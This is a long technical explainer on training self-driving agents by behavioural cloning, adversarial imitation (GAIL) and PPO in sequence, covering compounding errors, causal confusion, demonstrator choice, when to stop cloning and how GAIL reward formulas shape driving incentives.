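# Training self-driving agents first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning: stages, mixing schedules and safety

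## Behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PPO, and why they are trained in sequence

A self-driving agent turns a car's sensor data into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can write its rules by hand or train a neural network, and there are two broad ways to train one. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded driving by an expert, usually a person. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network drives by itself, nearly always in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward at each moment. Training then makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Many driving agents are trained both ways, with imitation first.

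Three algorithms recur in this work. Behavioural cloning (BC) copies driving directly from recordings. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also copies, but by trial and error, with a second network scoring how expert-like the driving looks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm and needs no expert. The three are run in sequence mainly because they have different requirements and fail in different ways.

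### Driving as a sequence of decisions

Researchers usually describe driving as a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent makes a series of choices, each affecting what it faces next. At every time step the agent receives an observation $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets a reward $r_t$. In Couto and Antonelo's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving on Urban Environments* (2021), for example, the observation consists of three front camera images, the car's speed, the next point on the route and a command such as "turn left", and the action consists of steering and throttle. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is a network with weights $\theta$ that gives the probability of each action for each observation.

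A car is doing 36 km/h on a two-lane street, and a delivery van is parked half in its lane 60 metres ahead. At ten decisions a second, the car makes sixty before it reaches the van. A good driver eases off, looks for oncoming traffic, moves out, passes and moves back in. No single action is difficult, but early actions limit later ones, so a car still doing 36 km/h ten metres from the van has few good options.

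Reinforcement learning handles this by maximising the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, and small changes in it greatly affect how much later events count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision sixty steps away has 55% of its full weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it has less than 0.2%, so the crash barely affects the return for the first decisions on the approach to the van, even though they lead to it. Published driving agents have used both values.

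The observation is also incomplete, since the van may hide a pedestrian. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that all the algorithms below still run on such partial views but perform worse, and that including recent frames in the input recovers some of the lost performance.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats driving as ordinary supervised learning. Someone records $M$ pairs of observation and expert action, and an optimiser adjusts the weights until the network gives the expert's actions a high probability:

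$$L_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

If the policy is a normal distribution of fixed width centred on the predicted steering angle, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between that angle and the expert's.

Behavioural cloning learns from recorded driving alone, so it needs no simulator or reward function. The agent doesn't drive during training, so it can't crash. Training also converges quickly, after a few passes through the data.

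Behavioural cloning does not account for the consequences of an error. A two-degree steering error adds the same amount to the loss on an empty road as it does beside the van. Most of the recordings also show empty road. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) examined a random sample of logs from the robotaxi company Waymo in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. In about half of the sample, the recording car was the only road user moving, and in another quarter the others were not necessarily close enough to affect it.

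### Why small cloning errors grow

A cloned driver's actions determine its next inputs. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the right on the way to the van. The next image shows the car nearer the kerb than the expert ever was, and the network has few examples from that position, so its next action is likely to be worse. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem, covariate shift, as a mismatch between the situations used in training, which come from the expert's driving, and those the finished policy meets, which come from its own. The cloning loss cannot reveal the problem because it is an open-loop measure, which compares the network's outputs with a recording without using them to move the car. The drift appears only in closed loop, when the outputs control the car.

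The standard bound on the damage appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, measured on the expert's own situations, and let a drive last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

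where $J$ is the total cost of a drive. One factor of $T$ is there because the clone has $T$ chances to make a mistake. The other is there because each mistake can spoil everything after it: once the car has left the situations in the recordings, nothing in its training limits what it does for the remaining steps.

At a 1% error rate, a car would average one mistake in 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving, if mistakes had no after-effects. The bound allows 100 mistakes, one at every step, so it guarantees nothing in this case. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%, and a car that never recovered from its first would spend an average of 37 of those steps in trouble. Ross and colleagues also quote a formula from an earlier sequence-prediction problem, in which each output becomes the next input. It gives about 29 mistakes for the same numbers. At a 0.1% error rate it gives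 4.7, compared with 0.1 if mistakes were independent.

All of this is a worst case. In real cars, small errors often do no harm, because a road looks much the same from ten centimetres to the side.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action it should have taken, those labels join the dataset, and training repeats. Now $\epsilon$ measures mistakes in the learner's own situations, and the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, which is linear in $T$ as long as $u$ stays small. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A twitch of the wheel forty metres before the van adds almost nothing, but the same twitch level with the van's rear corner causes a collision that no expert can undo, and $u$ can be as large as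 $T$. The linear guarantee is therefore weakest in situations close to a crash. DAgger also needs an expert available to label situations that competent drivers do not get into.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning from recordings alone can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth if it uses the logarithmic loss given above and one network shared across all time steps, the expert is deterministic, and the network can represent that expert exactly. They also showed that having the expert label situations the learner reaches cannot do better without further assumptions about the class of policies.

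Steering is a harder case because its actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with such actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system under control is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the milder bounds do not suit continuous control, because they require a closeness to the expert that is not feasible to estimate there. The $T^2$ bound also fits poorly, because a clone almost never reproduces the expert's steering angle exactly, so a strict count of mismatches puts $\epsilon$ near 1 and makes the bound useless. The *Pitfalls* paper also finds that expert data with good coverage avoids the compounding, even under unstable dynamics.

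Cloned drivers can also suffer from causal confusion, which *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes as relying on things that correlate with the expert's action instead of on its causes. In recordings of cars approaching parked vans, a car that is already slowing down usually continues to slow down. A network that receives the car's recent speeds can therefore predict most of the braking, and reach a low loss on the recordings, without using the image of the van. On the road, no expert starts the braking, so the cue never appears and the car does not slow down. Unlike covariate shift, which involves a shortage of examples away from the expert's path, this failure can happen on that path.

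### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dealt with drift by letting the learner drive during training. A second network, the discriminator $D(s,a)$, estimates the probability that a given pair of situation and action came from the expert. It trains as an ordinary classifier on a mixture of expert pairs and the learner's own:

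$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

The learner's reward at each step comes from the same network:

$$r(s,a) = -\log(1 - D(s,a))$$

The reward is 2.3 for an action to which the discriminator gives a 90% chance of being the expert's, 0.69 for a 50% chance, and 0.11 for a 10% chance. Labels differ between papers, so they are worth checking before comparing results. In Ho and Ermon's original paper, $D$ is high for the learner and $\log D$ is a cost. Most modern code, as Santana points out, uses the convention shown here. Combining the labels from one convention with the reward from the other would reward the learner for driving unlike the expert.

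In each round, the current policy drives in the simulator to collect data, the discriminator trains on that data alongside the demonstrations, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the policy to earn more reward from the updated discriminator. Unlike behavioural cloning, this method accounts for the later effects of an action. The policy is trained to maximise reward over a whole stretch of driving, so a steering choice that leaves the car in an odd position two seconds later reduces the total.

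Ho and Ermon used TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, for the policy update, and Couto and Antonelo used PPO itself. So when a curriculum goes from GAIL to PPO, the source of the reward changes, but the learning algorithm may not.

GAIL requires demonstrations and a simulator, but no hand-written reward and no expert to query during training. It works with few demonstrations. Across nine simulated control tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid robot, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of expert performance. Cloning was more data-efficient on one task, a simple reaching arm. GAIL needed a lot of simulated experience, about as much as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts. Ho and Ermon suggested reducing this by starting from a policy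 trained by behavioural cloning.

GAIL also has a safety weakness, because it does not distinguish crashes from other departures from expert behaviour. Scraping a van scores badly because no expert did it, and a harmless stop in an unusual place can score badly for the same reason. Adversarial training can also be unstable.

### Proximal policy optimization

PPO improves a policy from its own recent driving. It needs a simulator and a reward function, such as points for progress and a large penalty for a collision.

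The first job in each round is to work out which actions did better than expected. A second network, the critic, predicts the discounted future reward $V(s)$ from each situation. After each step the algorithm computes the surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and adds up the surprises that follow, with shrinking weights, to get the advantage of the action:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

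Suppose the critic predicts 20 points of future reward just before the car hits the van, and the collision costs 100 points and ends the drive. The surprise is −120. With the settings Couto and Antonelo used, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the action one second earlier receives 54% of that, about −65, and the action three seconds earlier receives 16%. The penalty therefore also applies to actions taken when braking would still have helped. Its size depends on the critic's predictions, so an untrained critic is one of the main hazards when a cloned policy enters this stage.

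The second job is to change the policy without changing it too much. Let $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the ratio between the new and old probability of the action the car actually took. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, PPO maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

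If braking had a positive advantage, making it more likely raises the objective, but only up to a 20% increase. If it had a negative advantage, making it less likely raises the objective until the decrease reaches 20%. Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the full penalty still applies when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. In practice, the loss also includes the critic's prediction error and often a bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

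Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested how much clipping contributes. They trained on seven simulated robot tasks for a million steps each and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a penalty in place of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot far worse than random. Such a collapse wastes computing time when a policy starts from random weights, but in a cloned policy it could also erase the driving skill learned by imitation. Clipping does not fully prevent this, because it limits each update relative to the previous policy, not the cloned one, and many small updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

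PPO is weak at the start because it learns only from what it tries. A randomly initialised network rarely reaches the van in a sensible position, so it gets little experience of passing it. The events that matter most are also rare, and Bronstein and colleagues add that a reward function matching human expectations of driving is hard to write. Qu and colleagues note that each failure shows the learner only the outcome, "a collision or a low reward", and not what it should have done instead.

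### Why cloning comes first

These gaps are the reason to train in sequence. Cloning produces a policy that can hold a lane and slow for traffic, using some recordings and a short training run. But good drivers make few mistakes, so their recordings teach the policy little about what happens after one, or how to recover from, say, a drift towards the kerb. Reinforcement learning supplies that experience by trying variations on what the policy already does. When the policy already drives competently, these variations bring the car to the van at a plausible speed, slightly early or late, or slightly wide or close, so scoring them gives useful comparisons.

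Starting reinforcement learning from a cloned policy in this way is called a warm start, and the point where reward replaces demonstrations as the main learning signal is called the hand-off. GAIL can be used between cloning and reinforcement learning because it lets the policy train in closed loop before anyone has written a reward.

The argument gives a good reason to expect useful experience sooner, but it does not guarantee that the agent will keep good behaviour or lose bad behaviour when it moves to the next training stage.

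### History: from ALVINN to CIRL

Researchers used behavioural cloning for driving before most of the theory about it existed. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau described in 1989, steered a vehicle with a neural network trained on camera images. DAgger followed in the early 2010s, GAIL in 2016 and PPO in 2017. Also in 2017, Codevilla and colleagues added route commands to cloning to specify which way the vehicle should turn at a junction.

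An early agent to put the two stages together for urban driving from camera images was CIRL, from Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*. They cloned a policy from 14 hours of driving in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and then trained it for 300,000 steps, about 12 hours of simulated driving, with DDPG, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from PPO. The reinforcement-learning agent they compared it with had used 10 million steps. On the hardest task, reaching a destination among moving cars and pedestrians, these were the percentages of successful episodes:

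| Test condition | Imitation only | RL only | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 83 | 7 | 82 |
| New weather | 82 | 2 | 80 |
| New town | 38 | 2 | 41 |
| New town and new weather | 42 | 4 | 62 |

Only the last row supports training in sequence. In the other three, the second stage made almost no difference on this task, though it helped more on simpler routes without traffic. The tests used 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and weather set, so even the twenty-point gap is a rough estimate.

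The large lead over reinforcement learning alone is weaker evidence for the warm start than it appears, because the reinforcement learning figures came from an earlier paper that used a different algorithm and reward. Liang and colleagues also tried a related method without starting from the cloned policy. They report that it was still "quite bad" after several days of simulated driving, but give no numbers.

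CIRL's reward also shows how hard rewards are to write. It gave points for speed and took away 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian or for overlapping the opposite lane. If a van blocked the lane, spending two seconds over the centre line to pass it would lose about 880 points, at ten steps a second and with CIRL's discount factor of 0.9, and the points for speed could make up only about a quarter of that. Hitting the van would lose 100 points and end the episode, while waiting behind it for ever would lose none.

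### Three meanings of "safer"

People who recommend starting from imitation often say that it is safer, and they can mean three separate things.

One is training-time safety, meaning that the agent crashes less while it is still learning. It can be measured by counting collisions from the first step of reinforcement learning onwards, with and without the warm start. Those collisions would rule the method out on a real road, whereas in a simulator they use up computing time.

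Another claim is that training is more stable, meaning that repeated runs give similar results, scores do not collapse halfway, and learning converges sooner. Couto and Antonelo added a cloning loss to GAIL, with a weight that shrank over time, and found faster convergence and steadier training. Plain GAIL also learned to drive the whole route, so their result is about training and not about how safe the trained driver is.

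The last is that the finished driver has fewer collisions in closed-loop tests, preferably on roads and in traffic it has not encountered before. Studies such as those on BC-SAC, a Waymo method that combines imitation with reinforcement learning, test this.

An agent can be safe in one of these senses and not in another. One that crashes thousands of times in simulation may end up the safest on the road because it has experienced the consequences of crashing. Qu and colleagues build on that idea by using deliberately weak drivers to produce failures in simulation for their system to learn from. Conversely, a cautious warm start could prevent most early crashes without changing the final collision rate. CIRL's figures come closest to the third sense, but they count both a crash and a missed destination as a failed episode, and the paper gives no count of collisions during its 300,000 training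 steps.

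## Preparing the imitation stage

When reinforcement learning begins, the cloned policy determines which situations the car gets into and which actions it tries there. Engineers shape both beforehand by choosing the demonstrator, the training examples, the network's inputs and when to stop cloning.

### Choosing the demonstrator

Demonstrations can come from people or from programs. The choice affects whether anyone can later label the situations the learner encounters.

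| Source | Attraction | Weakness | Can it label the learner's own situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving logs | Real traffic and human judgement | Few mistakes, so few recoveries | No, because the log only covers the human's path |
| Rule-based controller | Cheap and unlimited in simulation | Handles only what its rules anticipate | Yes |
| Planner with privileged information | Drives well in dense traffic | Can react to things the learner cannot see | Yes |
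| Suboptimal policy | Easy to obtain | A clone inherits its faults | Yes, with the same faults |

A privileged planner reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator. It may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, and the recording then shows a car braking for no visible reason. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this mismatch in CARLA. They removed road users outside the learner's camera view from the planner's inputs, slowed the planner down at night and in heavy rain, and widened its safety margins for turns across oncoming traffic. They then trained the same network once on data from the original planner and once on the same amount of data from the modified one. On routes of about 2 km, the learner's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The planner's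 own score stayed the same, so it is a poor guide to how well a network trained on the planner's data will drive.

No reinforcement learning followed in that experiment. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *PIRLNav*, did test the next stage, with a simulated robot that searches unfamiliar houses for an object such as a bed. They compared three sources, each with about 12 million steps of demonstrations:

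- people steering the robot
- a program that explored systematically until it spotted the object
- a program that used a map of the house to take the shortest path

The clones found the object in 64.1%, 44.9% and 6.4% of trials respectively. The shortest-path clone did badly because it had no map and its demonstrations never showed how to search.

Ramrakhya and colleagues then tested whether the source of the demonstrations still mattered when the clones were equally good. From each source they picked a clone with about 48% success in the training houses and trained it further with a distributed version of PPO. In new houses, the clone trained on human demonstrations then reached 66.1% success, compared with 51.3% for systematic exploration and 43.6% for shortest paths. Two clones with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how much reinforcement learning improves them. It is less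 certain that human driving logs have the same advantage, since the robot had no traffic to deal with.

A demonstrator does not have to drive well to be useful, if it shows a manoeuvre that the learner would be unlikely to find. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, trapped a simulated car behind two slow vehicles on a highway. To get out, the car had to slow down and then change lanes behind one of them, losing reward before gaining any. A simple rule-based controller did this reliably but slowly. The researchers added 200 episodes of its driving to the training data of soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can reuse old data. Demonstrations made up 60% of the training samples at first and none after 1,000 episodes. A penalty that weakened over time kept the policy close to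 the controller's choices.

| Method | Escaped (%) | Total reward | Crashed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 100 | 24.7 | 0 |
| SAC alone | 0 | 21.3 | 0 |
| GAIL on the controller's driving | 0 | 22.4 | 5 |
| SAC with demonstrations only | 100 | 36.7 | 5 |
| SAC with penalty only | 0 | 26.8 | 0 |
| SAC with both | 100 | 44.9 | 0 |

The combined method far outscored its demonstrator, while SAC alone learned only to follow the slow vehicles. However, the setup put SAC alone at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8 at two decisions a second, so a reward ten seconds away had about 1% of its full weight. A factor of 0.9 or higher would have given the later payoff more weight. The researchers also trained and tested in the same single scenario and had no separate cloning stage. PPO learns only from its own recent driving, so in a PPO curriculum the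 cloned policy itself would need to include the escape manoeuvre when PPO training starts.

### Rare manoeuvres and missing recoveries

Balanced sampling is one remedy for recordings that mostly show uneventful driving. Engineers tag each stretch of driving by manoeuvre and draw training examples by tag. Suppose lane following fills 90% of a dataset, turns 9% and passing parked vehicles 1%. A random batch of 256 examples would contain, on average, two or three of passing parked vehicles. Sampling the three manoeuvres equally would raise that to about 85, and sampling each in proportion to the square root of its share would give about 19.

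With equal shares, the network trains repeatedly on the same few passing examples and may memorise them. Passing also appears 33 times as often in training as in traffic, so the network may pull out when the expert would have waited.

For driving, the support for balanced sampling is mostly practitioners' advice, although there is a measurement from IRL-DAL, a curriculum that uses all three methods. Ramrakhya and colleagues used a related technique, giving extra weight to steps where the expert's action changed, but their comparisons do not isolate its effect.

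No sampling rule can supply recoveries that nobody recorded. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) created them artificially for an early Waymo system. They took a logged stretch of driving, shifted the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the new position, to the original end. The second half of that path shows the network how to recover. These examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve off course. The method was easy to apply because the network's input was a top-down drawing of the scene, which software can redraw from any position much more easily than it can alter camera images.

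In 20 runs that started off-centre before a bend, the plain clone never recovered, while the clone trained with perturbed examples recovered in half. Perturbation did not help the clone avoid a parked car. Both clones hit it about half the time, even with 26 million training examples. The final version hit it in 10% of runs. It was trained with extra losses for collisions and for leaving the road, and it ignored the imitation losses on a random half of the examples. The extra losses partly served the purpose of a reward in reinforcement learning.

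DAgger, the procedure from Ross and colleagues in which an expert labels the learner's own situations, collects real errors instead of invented ones. In practice the expert shares the driving at first, because a weak clone left alone would spend its time in hopeless positions. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the policy that drives in round $i$ as

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^{*} + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i$$

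where $\pi^{*}$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}_i$ the current clone and $\beta_i$ the expert's share. The average of $\beta_i$ over all rounds must tend to zero, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). Starting at 1 and halving the share each round satisfies this. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

In a simulator, a rule-based or privileged planner can label every step with almost no effort. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, explains that a human log can't do this because once the car leaves the human's path, the log describes a different position, time and phase of the traffic. If the learner reaches a van two seconds later than the human did, copying the human's recorded pull-out may steer it into an oncoming car. In such situations, the *Lao Siji* recipe therefore takes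 only the car's sideways position in its lane from the log.

### The copycat problem

A network can rely on the wrong cue even when its training data has good coverage. For example, a cloned policy may predict braking from the fact that the car is already braking. This is called causal confusion, and *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that it is also known as the "inertia problem" and the "copycat problem". Removing past actions from the input does not fix it, because a network can infer them from successive camera frames.

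*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) illustrates the problem with a stationary car that has to start moving. If the expert waits for 99 steps and accelerates on the hundredth, a policy that repeats the previous action matches the expert 99% of the time but never moves. This policy would also be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, since it would spend nearly all its time standing still.

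Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of their training examples, which forced the network to find other reasons for slowing down. A more recent treatment is the open recipe in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from a driving research group. Its policy receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, the car's speed and up to three target points on the route ahead. Speed invites copying, because in ordinary driving the current speed predicts most of the future speed. Target points invite a different shortcut, in which the car steers towards the next point even if it lies off the road. The recipe holds both inputs back and trains in three stages:

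1. The network learns perception only, by marking out the road and other objects.
2. A planner joins it and learns to drive from the perception features and the car's speed, without target points.
3. The planner also receives target points, while the perception network stays fixed. Training hides each point 91% of the time, so about three quarters of the examples have none.

KE:SAI found that, with the same computing budget, adding target points last worked better than providing them from the start. The comparison did not cover speed, and the policy was not trained with reinforcement learning afterwards.

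The planner's loss also matters. If some drivers pass the van and others wait behind it, a network that minimises squared error learns the average of the two paths, which may lead into the van's rear corner. KE:SAI used a diffusion planner, which can represent both paths and output one of them. Keeping both should also help reinforcement learning, which can only compare options that the policy tries.

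### When to stop cloning

If imitation training stops too early, the policy rarely reaches outcomes that reinforcement learning can learn from. In the PIRLNav experiments, the robot got a reward only for finding the object, and reinforcement learning without any behavior cloning beforehand made almost no progress.

Stopping too late can leave a policy that hardly varies its actions. Suppose the policy outputs a normal distribution over steering angles, and cloning adjusts its width $\sigma$ as well as its centre. The average loss is then

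$$\log\sigma + \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

where $e$ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the centre and the expert's angle. The loss is lowest when $\sigma = e$. As the network fits or memorises the recordings, $e$ shrinks and $\sigma$ shrinks with it, and each halving lowers the loss by 0.69. Falling training loss and disappearing exploration are then the same process. If passing the van takes a steering angle at least 0.1 radians to the left of the centre, a policy with $\sigma = 0.05$ tries it about once in 44 decisions. With $\sigma = 0.02$, it tries it about once in 3.5 million.

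Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil is in Narrow Policy*, measured this narrowness in a driving model built on a vision-language model. They sampled eight four-second plans for each scene. On average the plans ended 0.20 m apart, but even the best of the eight ended 1.05 m from where the human driver went.

Chen and colleagues used GRPO, a relative of PPO without a critic, which scores each plan against the average of its group. If a clone succeeds in a scene 95% of the time, all eight plans succeed in 66% of groups, and groups with identical rewards provide no learning signal. Training on alternative safe paths, with rescaled outputs, widened the spread of the clone's plans to 0.80 m and slightly improved the average driving score. Reinforcement learning still collapsed to a score of 35.2 when they selected scenes by difficulty, compared with 87.6 for their best clone, but reached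 90.1 when they selected scenes with mixed outcomes. A clone with more varied plans may therefore not be enough without suitable training scenes.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, proved that ordinary cloning can give zero probability to actions the expert sometimes takes. Reinforcement learning that relies on the clone's own attempts then never discovers them. Their remedy widens the policy only where data is thin. In the simplest case, with $A$ possible actions, an action that the expert took $n$ times in $N$ visits to a situation gets probability

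$$\frac{n+1}{N+A}$$

Suppose the options are braking, holding speed and pulling out, and the expert braked on all four recorded visits. Ordinary cloning assigns braking a probability of 100%, while the formula assigns it 71% and each alternative 14%. If the expert had braked on all of 400 visits, the formula would assign braking 99.5%. The full method mixes the formula's distribution with the ordinary clone's.

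On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the researchers let each clone make 2,000 attempts, then used the outcomes to pick the best of several sampled actions at each step. Compared with ordinary cloning, success rose from 68% to 81%, from 77% to 85% and from 54% to 57%. With fixed random noise, success was 76% and 82% on the first two tasks, so most of the gain there came simply from adding variety.

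More demonstrations can still help. In PIRLNav, raising their number from 35,000 to 77,000 lifted the final success rate from 66.4% to 70.4%, although reinforcement learning added less when the cloned policy was already good. Training repeatedly on the same recordings carries more risk of narrowing the policy. The usual advice is to save the policy at intervals and start reinforcement learning from the earliest version that drives competently. These experiments explain why that might work, but none tested it as a stopping rule for driving.

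### A readiness check

The cloning loss is not enough to tell when the policy is ready. Bansal and colleagues' plain clone predicted the expert's path more accurately than their final version but drove far worse. In *Lao Siji*, longer offline imitation gave the lowest path error among comparable versions, but also added the most scenes with an at-fault failure. Its effect on the overall score was too small to distinguish from noise.

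Open-loop tests are still useful for rejecting poor clones, but a good result is not enough to accept one. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a comparison of five driving models, the model with the largest path error also drove worst in closed loop, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that a composite score for safety, progress and comfort ranked eight methods in nearly the same order as closed-loop tests did, with a correlation of 0.90. The score's collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, which could be chance with eight methods.

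The main test is therefore closed-loop driving on routes kept out of training, with collisions, departures from the road and failures to move counted separately. An average over all routes can hide a manoeuvre the clone cannot do. In *Lao Siji*, the final policy improved most over the offline-trained one in turns, where the number of scenes in which the car left its route fell from 21 to 3. Each manoeuvre also needs enough runs. After 20 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and after 100 it could be as high as 3%.

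The last check is the spread of actions, measured separately for each manoeuvre. Little variation is harmless on an empty road, but beside the van it leaves reinforcement learning without different outcomes to compare. One simple test, suggested by Chen and colleagues' measurements, is to run the clone eight times from the same starting point and see whether the outcomes differ. There is no established pass mark, but if all eight runs end in the same collision, more reinforcement learning from that starting point is unlikely to help until the clone is trained on more varied demonstrations or given a wider action distribution.

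## Adding adversarial imitation between cloning and reinforcement learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) can correct a cloned policy's drift before anyone has written a reward function. However, it adds a second network, the discriminator, which has to stay in balance with the policy during training. In several experiments, a good cloned policy got worse during GAIL training.

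### Where GAIL fits

GAIL can be used in three places in a curriculum. As a middle stage, it trains the cloned policy in the simulator until whole stretches of its driving resemble the demonstrations, and PPO then trains it on a task reward.

As an extra reward, the discriminator's score joins the task reward inside PPO:

$$r_t = w\,r_t^{\text{task}} + (1-w)\,r_t^{\text{GAIL}}$$

The task reward discourages crashes, and the GAIL reward discourages driving that avoids crashes but looks odd, such as constant weaving. Kinose and Taniguchi (2019), in *Integration of Imitation Learning using GAIL and Reinforcement Learning using Task-achievement Rewards*, gave this sum of rewards a theoretical basis and tested it on simulated robot arms. They treat "this action serves the task" and "an expert would do this" as independent events, so the probability of both is a product. The logarithm of that product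 is a sum, so maximising it means adding two rewards. IRL-DAL also uses a GAIL reward. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, trained GAIL on recorded traffic, then used its reward within PPO to keep simulated cars plausible while those cars created dangerous situations for testing self-driving software.

When GAIL replaces the task reward, it is the whole reinforcement-learning stage. Most of the driving experiments below never switch to a task reward, so there is little direct evidence for GAIL as a middle stage.

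### One training round

The settings that Couto and Antonelo used on a short route in CARLA show what happens in each round:

1. **Drive.** Ten copies of the simulator run the current policy for 240 steps each, which gives 2,400 pairs of observation and action. A collision or lane departure ends the drive. The next drive starts at the same spot 90% of the time and at a random point on the route otherwise, so the car practises most where it fails.
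2. **Update the discriminator.** It trains on a mixture of the new pairs and expert pairs.
3. **Score the actions.** The discriminator gives each of the 2,400 pairs a reward, and the critic's predictions turn the rewards into advantages.
4. **Update the policy.** PPO goes through the data four times in batches of 300, making 32 small updates with a clipping range of 0.1. It then discards the data.

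Some implementations swap the middle steps. In *Combining Model-Based Controllers and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Traffic Simulation*, Chen, Ji and colleagues score the driving before updating the discriminator, so the rewards come from the previous round's discriminator.

In GAIL the reward for an action changes every round, whereas in ordinary PPO it stays the same throughout training. Suppose the car weaves and passes the parked van 20 cm too close. At first the discriminator can recognise the learner by the weaving, and the close pass may hardly affect the score. Once the weaving has gone, the narrow gap is the clearest difference left, and the same pass may score much lower. The critic's predictions are always slightly out of date because it has learned from the old rewards.

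### Why the sign of the reward matters

The usual GAIL reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so every extra step adds to the total, however badly the car drives. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this can make finishing a task less rewarding than delaying it.

A car one step from the end of its route receives a reward of 2.30 if it finishes with $D = 0.9$, and then the drive is over. If it instead stops just short of the line and the discriminator gives that a 50% chance of being expert behaviour, it receives 0.69 at every step, which adds up to 69 with a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit. Even at $D = 0.1$, the total is 10.5. Finishing gives more reward only if the discriminator rates standing still below about 2.3%, which is unlikely when the recordings include cars waiting at lights and in queues. Waiting behind the van is favoured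 for the same reason, because a failed attempt to pass would end all future reward.

Two other formulas are in common use, and each creates a different incentive:

| Discriminator output $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| Effect on the car | Prolong the drive | End the drive | Depends on how it drives |

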